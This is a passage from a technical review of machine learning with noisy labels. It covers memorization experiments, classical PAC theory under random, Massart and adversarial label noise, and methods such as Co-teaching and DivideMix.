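At the start of training, g_c·g_n was negative, so the two groups' gradients partly opposed each other, but both losses still fell. The paper argues that the second rate can be larger because n_n is small. In small batches, by contrast, each batch contains different wrong labels, so an update that helps fit the wrong labels in one batch does little to fit those in the next.

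Wrong labels are fitted first only if their combined gradient is large for their number. A small n_n isn't enough, because a smaller group also tends to have a smaller total gradient. If all the examples had gradients of the same length and at right angles to one another, the loss would fall at the same rate per example in both groups. Opposition between the groups would then slow the smaller one more, since the negative product g_c·g_n is shared among fewer examples. But if 100 wrong labels produce as long a gradient as 900 correct ones, their loss falls nine times as fast per example. This shows how wrong labels could be fitted first, but it doesn't explain why they would have such large gradients.

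The paper also reports the effect on MNIST, but its evidence there doesn't support the claim. The table compares the paper's figures with the share of wrong labels that a network would match by chance. Each image has nine possible wrong labels, so if predictions are unrelated to which labels are wrong, a mistaken prediction matches the image's wrong label a ninth of the time.

| Noise rate | Epoch | Correct labels matched | Wrong labels matched | Wrong labels expected by chance |
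|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.9% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.3% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.9% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.1% | 5.7% | 5.8% |

In full-batch training an epoch is a single update, so the network in the first row had barely begun to learn. It misclassified 97% of the digits, and some of those mistakes were bound to match the wrong labels. These figures are no evidence that it had memorized any of those labels.

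Chance can't explain the result on modular addition, where a random answer matches a given wrong one less than 1% of the time. But that task also differs from image classification in that the networks fitted their whole training set quickly and learned to add much later, a delay known as grokking. Until then, the correct answers must have been nearly as arbitrary to the network as the wrong ones, so it had no easy pattern to learn first. The finding limits Arpit and colleagues' result to tasks with patterns that a network can learn quickly.

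Ordinary addition seems to be such a task, at least when models train on small batches. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the sums with wrong answers, although they had never seen those correct answers. They began to memorize the wrong answers after step 5,000. Both the task and the batch size differ from those in the modular experiments, so it is unclear which difference reversed the order.

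### Late layers or scattered neurons?

Two studies from 2021 placed memorization in the last few layers. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Robert Baldock, Hartmut Maennel and Behnam Neyshabur found that the earliest layer from which a nearest-neighbor vote could predict a mislabeled example's label was one of the final layers. Cory Stephenson and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* by measuring how complex the classes are in each layer's representation and how easily that layer can separate arbitrary groupings. They proposed regularizing the final layer to reduce memorization.

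These methods find where a wrong label becomes readable, but not which weights the network needs to produce that label. Those weights could be spread over every earlier layer.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested the weights directly. They trained two ResNets and a vision transformer on three image datasets, usually with 10% symmetric noise, and first compared the gradients from correct and wrong labels. The mislabeled images contributed a similar share of the gradient in every layer, about as much as all the correctly labeled images combined, and the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions.

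This opposition is weak evidence that memorizing wrong labels may do harm, though Maini and colleagues take it as a sign of that. The two gradients largely cancelled, and two vectors whose sum is much shorter than either must be about equal in length and nearly opposite. A network whose loss is no longer falling quickly will show this pattern at almost any noise rate, whether or not the wrong labels affect its predictions for new images.

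They next reset one layer of a trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting the final layers to their weights from before the network had memorized the wrong labels hardly changed its answers on the mislabeled images. Resetting some other layers did change them, but which layers mattered depended on the architecture and the dataset. Much the same layers mattered for correctly labeled images.

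A third test gives the clearest evidence against the late-layer account. Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and retrained that layer using only correctly labeled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all of the mislabeled images their wrong labels. The frozen layers must therefore have held the information needed to do this.

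This test can show only that a layer is unnecessary. If the wrong labels don't come back, the layer may have stored them, or retraining may have led to a different solution. In one MNIST network, over 70% of the wrong labels came back partway through retraining the fifth layer, but less than 10% remained at the end.

### Removing neurons one at a time

Maini and colleagues then looked for the individual neurons responsible for each memorized label, counting each channel (the output of one filter) as a neuron in convolutional layers. For a given training image, they used gradients to find the neuron whose removal would most damage the network's prediction for that image while sparing its predictions on the rest of the training set. They set that neuron's output to zero and repeated the search until the prediction for the image changed. To avoid exploiting tiny quirks of one image, they averaged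 the network's predictions over five slightly noisy copies of it.

They did this for 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images. They had to remove an average of 5.1 neurons to change the prediction for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. Removing fewer than ten was enough for over 90% of the mislabeled images. The removed neurons were scattered over many layers, in about the same proportions for both groups.

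The figure of ten is a count per image, not the total number of neurons that hold memorized labels. CIFAR-10 with 10% noise has 5,000 mislabeled training images, and a small ResNet has only a few thousand channels, so different images almost certainly share neurons.

A low count also doesn't prove that the label is stored in those neurons. Many features support the prediction "dog" for an ordinary dog, so removing a few still leaves others that support it. The prediction "ship" for a mislabeled dog has little support from the image, so any small disturbance might change it. The experiment shows that memorized predictions are fragile and that the network can lose one without losing much else, but it is weaker evidence of where the label is stored.

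Researchers used a training method called example-tied dropout to test whether memorization could be confined to chosen neurons. Some neurons are always active, and each training image also has a small set of its own that is active only when that image is in the batch. After training, the researchers switched off all the image-specific neurons.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of wrong labels the network reproduced from 99.3% to 3.1%, and test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. On MNIST, the share fell from 100% to 0.1%, but test accuracy hardly changed. With standard dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, a comparable network still memorized 99.5% of the wrong labels.

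However, accuracy on the correctly labeled CIFAR-10 training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images the network now got wrong were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled in the original dataset. This is the trade-off from the previous section, where a network can't easily distinguish a rare breed from a wrong label. The experiment shows that researchers can force memorization into particular neurons, but not that ordinary training does so.

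### Wrong answers built on correct ones

If memorized labels depend on weights throughout a network, the network might still compute the correct answer before it outputs the wrong one. Du and colleagues looked for this in their language models after training, when the models reproduced nearly every wrong answer. They applied each model's final output step to its internal state after every layer, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

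For the sums with wrong answers, a middle layer of the four-layer model gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. The last layer gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorized one about 100% of the time. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained from random weights on the same sums, also moved from correct to wrong answers in its later layers.

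Adding the two leading digits and ignoring any carry gives the correct first digit about half the time, so the 50% figure doesn't show that the middle layer had computed the whole sum. A different test gives better evidence that the model could still add. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit of an answer that the model had memorized wrongly, it completed the rest of the answer almost perfectly.

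Their second task shows that the memorized answer can depend on the correct reasoning. The models learned facts such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", and then had to answer questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A model could memorize a wrong answer without identifying Drew. But when the researchers erased the information about Drew from the model's internal state, the model became less likely to give the memorized answer. The effect was smaller than on questions the model answered correctly, which suggests that the memorized answers also depended on other information, such as the names in the question.

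Du and colleagues tracked changes in single neurons in the addition model. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Before memorization, its activation for 3536 + 4028 = 7564 was 2.07. After the model memorized the wrong answer 6108, the activation for that sum was 0.18, though the neuron's broader pattern was still recognizable. Replacing the later layers' activations with those from before memorization removed much of the support for wrong answers and hardly affected new sums.

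When the model replaces a correct answer with a memorized wrong one, it still reuses the steps that produce correct answers, with small local changes, so it is misleading to say that it overrides its arithmetic. This reuse helps explain why the wrong answers did little harm to the model's accuracy on new sums. Du and colleagues used only 2% to 10% noise in models trained from scratch, and they expect generalization to collapse if noise keeps increasing. Larger pretrained models may also memorize differently.

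### Extracting a rule at 80% noise

Modular addition allows a more exact test at much higher noise, because researchers know what a network that has learned the rule should look like. If the hidden neurons square their inputs, a network can solve the task with weights that follow cosine waves. For one neuron with frequency ω, the weights for the inputs a and b and for a candidate answer k are

cos(2πωa/113 + φ)

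cos(2πωb/113 + ψ)

cos(2πωk/113 + φ + ψ)

The neuron adds the first two and squares the result, which produces, among other terms, a wave that depends on a + b. Multiplying that by the third gives

½ cos(2πω(a + b − k)/113)

plus terms that cancel across neurons with different values of φ and ψ. The remaining term is largest when k equals a + b modulo 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

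Networks with the more common ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, have no such exact solution. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found similar waves in their weights, even after training on noisy answers. The researchers then kept only each neuron's strongest frequency. In networks trained with 80% noise, this raised test accuracy to nearly 100%, although only about 1,300 of the roughly 6,400 training pairs had correct answers. The discarded frequencies reproduced many of the wrong answers but were little use on new pairs.

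The filter supplies part of the rule, because it forces every neuron into the form of the known solution. This helps a little, since the filter also improved networks trained without noise. But the filter doesn't set the offsets φ and ψ. In the trained networks, the offset of the output wave was close to φ + ψ, as the solution requires, so training must have found that relation despite the noise.

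Removing whole neurons improved test accuracy much less than filtering frequencies did, and mostly at low noise. The researchers ranked neurons by how strongly they could affect the output and kept the subset that did best on correctly labeled validation pairs. Each neuron apparently carries part of the rule and part of the memorized noise, at different frequencies. This fits with Maini and colleagues' results, because removing only a few neurons can break one memorized label, but breaking thousands of labels this way would damage neurons that the rule also uses.

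The filter has no obvious counterpart for photographs, because nobody knows in advance what form a correct rule would take. It partly worked on a transformer trained on modular addition. Keeping only 20 frequencies in the output layer cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

### Hidden layers and the output layer

For image networks, Umar and colleagues compared representations without assuming any rule. Their measure asks whether images that are close together in one representation, A, are also close in another, B. For each of N images, they find its nearest neighbor in A and look up that neighbor's rank in B, where rank 0 is the closest. The score is

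Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × average rank

A score of 0 means that every image's nearest neighbor in A is also its nearest neighbor in B. If the two representations are unrelated, the average rank among the 2,000 test images is about 1,000 and the score is about 1.

In very wide networks, the hidden layers of two networks with different starting weights were nearly equivalent, with scores near 0, whatever the noise rate. Hidden layers trained with moderate noise also carried almost the same information as those trained on correct labels. The final outputs, before conversion to probabilities, became nearly equivalent between networks only when the labels were correct. With noisy labels, they differed even at the largest widths, by an amount that depended on the noise rate.

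This suggests that noise mainly affects the last step, but a score near 0 doesn't show that training produced good features. In very wide networks, untrained hidden layers with random weights were also nearly equivalent to layers trained on correct labels. Some of the apparent resistance to noise may therefore come from width, since a wide enough layer preserves most of the information in its input. Width can't explain all of it, because hidden layers trained on completely random labels were less informative than untrained ones.

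The result also seems to conflict with the retraining test. Maini and colleagues replaced the last layer with one trained only on correct labels, and the network again predicted the wrong labels, so the earlier layers must have changed to accommodate them. However, they tested the mislabeled training images themselves, while Umar and colleagues compared representations of test images. Both results could hold if wrong labels change how a network represents the images that carry them but barely change how it represents other images. Gu and colleagues' nearest-neighbor votes did use mislabeled training images, but their results varied with the architecture. Testing both kinds of image in the same networks, at several widths, would show whether this explanation is right.

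## What does classical theory say about learning from randomly flipped labels?

A learning algorithm can recover an almost perfect rule from labels that are wrong nearly half the time, if the errors are random and the algorithm chooses from a limited set of rules. Angluin and Laird (1988) proved this for tasks with two classes in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. In their model, a faulty labeler flips each label independently with the same probability ρ, which is symmetric noise with K = 2. ρ must be below one half, because at ρ = 0.5 the labels would contain no information about the correct rule.

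They used Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of successful learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must find a rule whose clean error is below a chosen target α. As Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the definition also assumes that the correct rule belongs to a class of candidate rules known in advance.

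### The rule with the fewest disagreements

If every label is correct, the algorithm can pick any rule in the class that fits all the training examples. If even one label is wrong, the class may contain no such rule, so Angluin and Laird instead pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

The earlier formula for noisy error shows why this works. With two classes it becomes

noisy error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

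where e is the clean error. The two errors rise and fall together, so with unlimited data the rule with the fewest disagreements is the correct one. In a small sample, a bad rule may come out ahead by luck.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out how many examples prevent this. Any rule with a clean error of α or more has a disagreement rate at least α(1 − 2ρ) above that of the correct rule. If the sample measures every rule's disagreement rate to within half of that gap, no bad rule can win. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its true value, says that n examples mismeasure a given rule by that much with probability at most

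2 exp(−nα²(1 − 2ρ)²/2)

For a class of N rules, the probability of mismeasuring at least one of them is at most N times this. Setting the total to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (α²(1 − 2ρ)²)

The table applies this to 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure.

| Noise rate ρ | Disagreement, correct rule | Disagreement, rule with 5% clean error | 1/(1 − 2ρ)² | Sufficient examples |
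|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 1 | 9,800 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 23% | 2.8 | 27,100 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 41% | 25 | 244,000 |
| 0.45 | 45% | 45.5% | 100 | 976,000 |

At ρ = 0.45, the gap between the two rules is a tenth of its noise-free size. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting this smaller gap takes a hundred times as many examples.

The absolute numbers are pessimistic. A different argument shows that 230 examples are enough here without noise, and Laird later replaced the 1/α² in the noisy formula with 1/α. However, according to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, the number of examples sufficient for this method does grow with noise as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², and no proof can improve on that bound by much.

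The algorithm doesn't need ρ as an input. The correct rule disagrees with a share ρ of the labels, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules on a large sample estimates ρ.

### When the class can fit every label

Both the estimate and the guarantee depend on having a limited class of rules. Suppose instead that a model can fit every possible labeling of its n training inputs. It can then express at least 2ⁿ different rules, so ln(2N/δ) is more than 0.69n, and the formula asks for more than

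1.38n / (α²(1 − 2ρ)²)

examples. This is always more than n, so no training set is ever large enough. With a 5% target and ρ = 0.2, the formula asks for over 1,500 times as many examples as there are.

The same limit applies to infinite classes. Their size is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Angluin and Laird report that random flips don't change which classes are learnable, since the VC dimension has to be finite with or without them. But the number of examples required grows with the VC dimension, which is at least n for a model that can fit any labels on its n training examples. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels suggest that large image networks can do this.

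This doesn't prove that interpolating models predict badly, since the formula gives a sufficient number of examples, not a necessary one. But counting disagreements no longer separates good rules from bad ones. The nearest-neighbor rule and memorize-and-smooth, for example, both have zero disagreements but very different clean errors. The correct rule disagrees with about a share ρ of the training labels, so an algorithm that only minimized disagreements would choose either one over it. The result would depend on how the algorithm chose among the rules that fit perfectly, which the classical theorem doesn't specify. The noise estimate also fails, because the lowest disagreement rate is zero whatever the value of ρ.

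### Learning from averages

Even in a limited class, finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take too long. Angluin and Laird proved that this problem is NP-complete for rules as simple as a checklist of required features, which means it probably has no efficient general solution. They avoided this search by testing each feature separately.

Suppose that an animal is a dog only if it meets every requirement on an unknown checklist, and that each label is flipped with probability ρ = 0.2. If barking is on the list, no silent animal is a dog, so only the 20% of silent animals with flipped labels are labeled "dog". If wearing a collar isn't on the list, some animals without collars are dogs. If half of them are, the share of animals without collars labeled "dog" is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 50%. The algorithm keeps the barking requirement and drops the collar requirement without comparing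 whole checklists.

Kearns turned this idea into a general method in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998). In his model, the algorithm can only query how often a yes-or-no property of an input and its label holds, and each answer is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. It has no access to individual examples, so it cannot memorize their labels.

To see how noisy data can supply a clean answer, suppose the query asks what share of photographs show a dog with pointed ears. Let a be the true share and p the share with pointed ears, whether or not they show dogs. Measuring p requires no labels. Among the photographs with pointed ears, dogs keep the label "dog" with probability 1 − ρ and the other animals receive it with probability ρ, so the share labeled "dog" in the noisy data is

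a′ = (1 − ρ)a + ρ(p − a) = ρp + (1 − 2ρ)a

Solving for the true share gives

a = (a′ − ρp)/(1 − 2ρ)

If half of the photographs show pointed ears, 28% show pointed ears and have the label "dog", and ρ = 0.2, the true share that show pointed ears and are dogs is (0.28 − 0.10)/0.6 = 0.30. Dividing by 1 − 2ρ also multiplies any sampling error in a′ by 1/(1 − 2ρ), so keeping the same tolerance takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples, the same factor as before. If ρ is unknown, the algorithm can try many values and keep the rule that agrees best with the noisy labels.

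Kearns proved that any class of rules that can be learned efficiently from such queries can also be learned efficiently from randomly flipped labels, as long as the flip rate is below one half. Almost every efficient algorithm known at the time had a version that used only queries. He also showed that the flip rate may vary over time, for example because an annotator makes more mistakes one afternoon, as long as it averages less than one half and doesn't depend on the example. Shuffling the data makes these periods of frequent flips behave much like ordinary random noise.

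### Parity functions

Parity functions were the notable exception. Each input is a list of d yes-or-no features, and the label indicates whether an odd number of features in some unknown subset are "yes". Without noise, the subset is easy to find, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination solves the system. With noise, some of the equations are false, and elimination carries their errors into the solution.

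Averages don't help identify the correct parity function either. When all inputs are equally likely, any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of them, so almost any average comes out the same whichever function is correct. Kearns proved that for any single query, the variance of the true answer across all parity functions of d features is at most 1/2^(d+2). With 100 features, the answers typically differ by less than one part in 10¹⁵, far below any practical tolerance.

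The noisy examples contain enough information. There are 2^d parity functions, so the logarithm in the sample-size formula grows only in proportion to d. Searching for the right function is hard, since 100 features give about 10³⁰ candidates. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) describes an algorithm slightly faster than exponential. The algorithm is efficient when the label depends only on a few features at the start of the list. This result was the first proof that some problems are efficiently learnable under random flips but not from statistical queries.

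### Flip rates that vary between examples

Massart noise is instance-dependent noise in which each input x has its own unknown flip rate ρ(x), anywhere from zero to a cap ρ below one half.

The correct rule's noisy error equals the average flip rate, and the noisy error of a rule with true error e is at least (1 − 2ρ)e higher. The correct rule therefore still disagrees least with the noisy labels, and the gap of α(1 − 2ρ) remains, so the number of examples needed hardly changes.

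The cap on the rate of wrong labels has to hold for every input, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give a numerical example that can be applied to telling dogs from wolves. Suppose all the photographs show dogs, and 10% of them are huskies. Annotators label huskies "wolf" 60% of the time and other dogs "wolf" 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that calls huskies wolves disagrees with only 47.2%. The wrong rule therefore fits the labels better, even though fewer than half of them are wrong.

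Massart noise makes the computation much harder, because Kearns's correction subtracts a known amount of noise, and under Massart noise that amount is unknown and can vary between inputs. Researchers have mostly studied this problem for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Efficient algorithms for learning halfspaces when every label is equally likely to be flipped date from the 1990s. Under Massart noise, no known efficient algorithm could guarantee even 49% error with flip probabilities capped at 1% until *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave one.

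Their algorithm is easiest to follow when no example lies very close to the true boundary. It starts by choosing weights w to minimize a loss. An example whose label contradicts the halfspace costs (1 − λ) times its distance from the boundary, and one whose label agrees earns back λ times its distance, with λ set to about ρ. If the label of x contradicts the halfspace with probability q, the expected loss is

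(q − λ)|w·x|

For the true halfspace, q is the flip rate ρ(x). If λ is at least ρ, no input adds to the total, so the minimum loss is at most zero. A halfspace with such a loss can't have an error rate above λ at every distance from its boundary, so beyond some distance its error rate must be about ρ or lower. The algorithm finds that distance, accepts the halfspace's answers for the inputs beyond it, and repeats on the rest, producing a list of halfspaces to apply in order. It needs more than one pass because, as Diakonikolas and colleagues prove, no convex loss minimized once over all inputs can guarantee a result reliably better than guessing.

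The final error against noisy labels is at most ρ plus an arbitrarily small amount. The best possible error is the average flip rate, which can be much lower. If 1% of photographs have a flip rate of 20% and the rest are always labeled correctly, the best possible error is 0.2%, but the guarantee is 20%. Diakonikolas and colleagues derive from their guarantee a clean error of at most 2ρ, or 40% here. When the classifier is wrong, the recorded label differs from its prediction with probability at least 1 − ρ, which gives a tighter limit on the clean error of about ρ/(1 − ρ), or 25%. Under random flips at the same rate, enough data brings the clean error arbitrarily close to zero.

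Later work suggests that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that no efficient algorithm based on statistical queries can achieve an error below ρ, even if nearly all the examples have no noise. An algorithm that looks at individual examples might do better, but *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) shows that, for small constant caps, no efficient algorithm of any kind can get its error below a constant multiple of ρ. The proof assumes that Learning with Errors, a noisy linear equation problem that cryptographers rely on, is as hard as they believe.

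These results are worst-case over all possible input distributions. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, efficient algorithms do approach the average flip rate. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) gives an algorithm for Gaussian inputs that first tests the data and, if they pass, comes close to the best possible error. But its sample size is d raised to a power that grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so at high noise it needs far more samples than learning under random flips does.

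### Errors chosen by an adversary

In the agnostic model, an adversary may change any labels, up to a fraction ρ of them. It could relabel every husky as a wolf, and no amount of data would reveal the mistake. Even for halfspaces, guaranteeing a result slightly better than guessing is computationally intractable in this model. Massart noise is easier because each input's correct label remains more likely than the wrong one.

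An adversary that can also replace the inputs does damage at much lower rates. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee a clean error below α if such an adversary controls a share α/(1 + α) of the examples. Diochnos gives a short proof, which works as follows for α = 5%. Suppose huskies make up 5% of the photographs, and the adversary replaces one random example in 21 with a husky labeled "wolf". On average, one of the other 20 is a correctly labeled husky. The algorithm therefore receives equally many huskies labeled "dog" and "wolf". It would receive the same mixture if huskies really were wolves, so it can't do better than guess. A wrong guess misclassifies every husky, which is an error of 5%. An adversary therefore needs to control only 4.8% of the examples to prevent any algorithm from guaranteeing an error below 5%, whereas random flips at 45% only increase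 the amount of data required.

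## How can training on mostly wrong labels still work?

Deep networks can learn accurate rules from data in which most labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random and the training set is large enough. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept every correctly labeled image and added α more examples for each, with labels drawn at random from all the classes. They then tested the networks on correctly labeled images.

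| Dataset | Random labels per clean label (α) | Labels that are correct | Labels in each wrong class | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | over 70% (top five guesses) |

A random label is sometimes correct, so on average 11 of every 101 MNIST labels were right, not just one. But the correct class led each wrong class by only one label in 101. A four-layer convolutional network reached 91% accuracy on this data, while a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only about 40%.

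### The most common label

These networks could succeed because the correct class was still the most common label for each kind of image. Under symmetric noise, its share of 1 − ρ is larger than each wrong class's ρ/(K − 1) as long as

ρ < (K − 1)/K

or 0.9 for ten classes. At ρ = 0.8, 900 dog photographs would include about 180 labeled "dog" and 80 labeled as each of the other nine classes. If all the errors went to "cat" instead, 720 would be labeled "cat". With errors of that kind, the limit is 0.5 however many classes there are.

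The correct label's small lead helps only if the model combines many labels. The nearest-neighbor rule copies one label, so at ρ = 0.8 it would be right about 20% of the time. Among 100 similar photographs of dogs, on average 20 would be labeled "dog" and about nine would have each wrong label, so "dog" would usually be the most common label.

Gradient descent also combines labels. In a large batch, the updates from random labels mostly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Rolnick and colleagues worked out what happens when the batch is infinitely large. The average loss is then proportional to

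−ln p_true − (α/K) Σ ln p_k

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. The loss is lowest when p_true = (1 + α/K)/(1 + α) and every other class gets (α/K)/(1 + α). On MNIST with α = 100, these are 0.109 and 0.099. The network is barely more confident in the correct class than in the others, but its top guess is still right. When they trained a small convolutional network directly on this loss, its accuracy didn't fall as α increased. With ordinary batches accuracy did fall, but less so when the batches were larger.

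More noise also requires more data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. Counting the random labels, the training set grew 23-fold, from 22,000 examples to 510,000. In classical theory, the sufficient number of examples grows as one over the square of the slope in the earlier formula for noisy test error. That slope, 1 − ρK/(K − 1), equals 1/(1 + α) here, so the theory predicts a 21.5-fold increase, or (51/11)². The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and two data points are a weak test, but the match suggests that random noise mainly makes the signal harder to measure.

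The errors don't have to be spread perfectly evenly across the wrong classes. On MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one, Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong label increasingly common. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that label was almost as common as the correct one.

### Human mistakes

Human annotators mislabel some images much more often than others, so the correct class can fail to be the most common label for some images even when most labels in the dataset are right. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR training images. Three workers labeled each CIFAR-10 image, and 17% to 18% of the labels in each set were wrong. Taking a majority vote reduced this to 9%. The researchers also built a harder set, called "worst", by using a wrong label wherever at least one worker had given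 one. In that set, 40.2% of the labels were wrong.

The published rates show that the mistakes cluster strongly. All three workers chose the correct label for 59.8% of the images and the same label for 60.3%, so they agreed on a wrong label for about 0.5%, or 240 images, which voting can't correct. Independent symmetric noise at the same rates would produce about three such images.

In CIFAR-100N, 40.2% of the labels are wrong, far below the 99% limit for symmetric noise with 100 classes. Yet for pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is a wrong one. A network that learned the most common label for every class would get these three wrong. (Some of the other "errors" are debatable. Workers often chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, when the official label was "flatfish".)

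Wei and colleagues also generated synthetic noise with the same transition matrix as the human labels, so that only the choice of mislabeled images differed. On the worst set, ordinary training reached 77.7% accuracy with human labels and 86.7% with synthetic ones. On CIFAR-100N, the gap was only 1.2 points. Experiments with synthetic noise can therefore overstate robustness to human errors, though sometimes only slightly.

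In large web datasets, it is harder to check whether the correct label is the most common one, because few images have verified labels. Clothing1M has a million pictures of clothes in 14 classes and an estimated noise rate of 38%, but that average doesn't show whether the correct label is the most common one for every kind of garment. The comparison by Wei and colleagues gives no estimated rate for WebVision, which has about 2.4 million images in 1,000 classes.

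### Filtering or more data?

Large noisy datasets have been useful for years. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's JFT-300M, a set of 300 million images with about 20% of labels wrong. Networks pretrained on it improved by a similar amount each time the number of images doubled. This shows that noisy data can help, but not that it is better than filtered data.

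For text, the best current evidence suggests that filtering helps when computing power is limited and may stop helping when it isn't. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained language models on a random sample of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They also trained models on five filtered versions, which kept 2% to 50% of the sample. Models with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample, however long they trained. Models with 330 million or more parameters did best on the full sample when trained for long enough.

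The computing power needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the amount of data. Extrapolating from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would outperform text selected by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so filtering is still worthwhile.

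Most of the text that these filters remove is repetitive, in another language or poorly written, rather than wrong in the way a wrong label is. Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order, and large models benefited from most of these mixtures. In the image experiments, too, irrelevant data was less harmful than mislabeled data. When Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labeled CIFAR-100 images, accuracy fell half as much as with mislabeled CIFAR-10 images. Randomly labeled images of static did no noticeable harm.

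False statements are more like wrong labels. If "The capital of France is Copenhagen" appears often in the training data, a model may learn the wrong capital. Mohri and colleagues name this as an exception to their result but argue that such text is rare. In a small check on four exam subjects, a language model judged that documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one. The check provides little evidence about topics on which false claims dominate.

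Web captions are closer to ordinary labels, since a caption can describe the wrong picture. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), by Sachin Goyal and colleagues, found that models trained on image-text pairs also need less filtering as computing power grows. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a method that alternates between training a model and using it to select pairs that are probably correct. Combining the selected pairs with unfiltered ones worked well because the unfiltered pairs preserved variety. These results favor light or partial filtering of captions over heavy filtering or none.

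### Selecting examples with small losses

Many methods for noisy labels select examples during training. They rely on the fact that networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones. Suppose that early in training a network gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat". The loss is −ln 0.90, or 0.11, if the recorded label is "dog", and −ln 0.02, or 3.9, if it is "cat".

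Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks with different starting weights:

1. Each network calculates the loss for every example in a batch.
2. It selects the examples with the smallest losses. The share it selects starts at 100% and falls over the first epochs to about 1 − ρ, so the method needs an estimate of the noise rate.
3. Each network then trains on the examples that the other one selected.

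The exchange matters because a network that chose its own examples would keep training on its own mistakes. Two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

This works less well when annotators' mistakes are plausible, because plausible wrong labels can also have small losses. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) lists Co-teaching's accuracy on human labels. With one worker's CIFAR-10 labels, it reached 87.8%, against 83.8% for ordinary training. But it did worse than ordinary training on the worst CIFAR-10 set (62.3% against 67.7%) and on CIFAR-100N (40.5% against 47.8%). Co-teaching+, a later version, beat ordinary training on both of these sets in experiments by Wei and colleagues.

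### Replacing suspicious labels

Co-teaching doesn't use the examples it rejects. DivideMix, published by Junnan Li, Richard Socher and Steven Hoi in 2020, keeps the images but replaces their labels. After a short period of ordinary training, it repeats these steps every epoch:

1. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for small losses and one for large ones, and uses them to estimate the probability c that each label is correct.
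2. If c is high, it keeps the example as labeled but mixes the recorded label with the network's prediction, giving them weights c and 1 − c.
3. If c is low, it discards the label and uses the average prediction of two networks instead.
4. It trains on blends of examples from both groups, and each network uses the split that the other one produced.

DivideMix was among the most accurate methods that Wei and colleagues tested. It reached 92.6% on the worst set and 71.1% on CIFAR-100N, compared with 77.7% and 55.5% for ordinary training.

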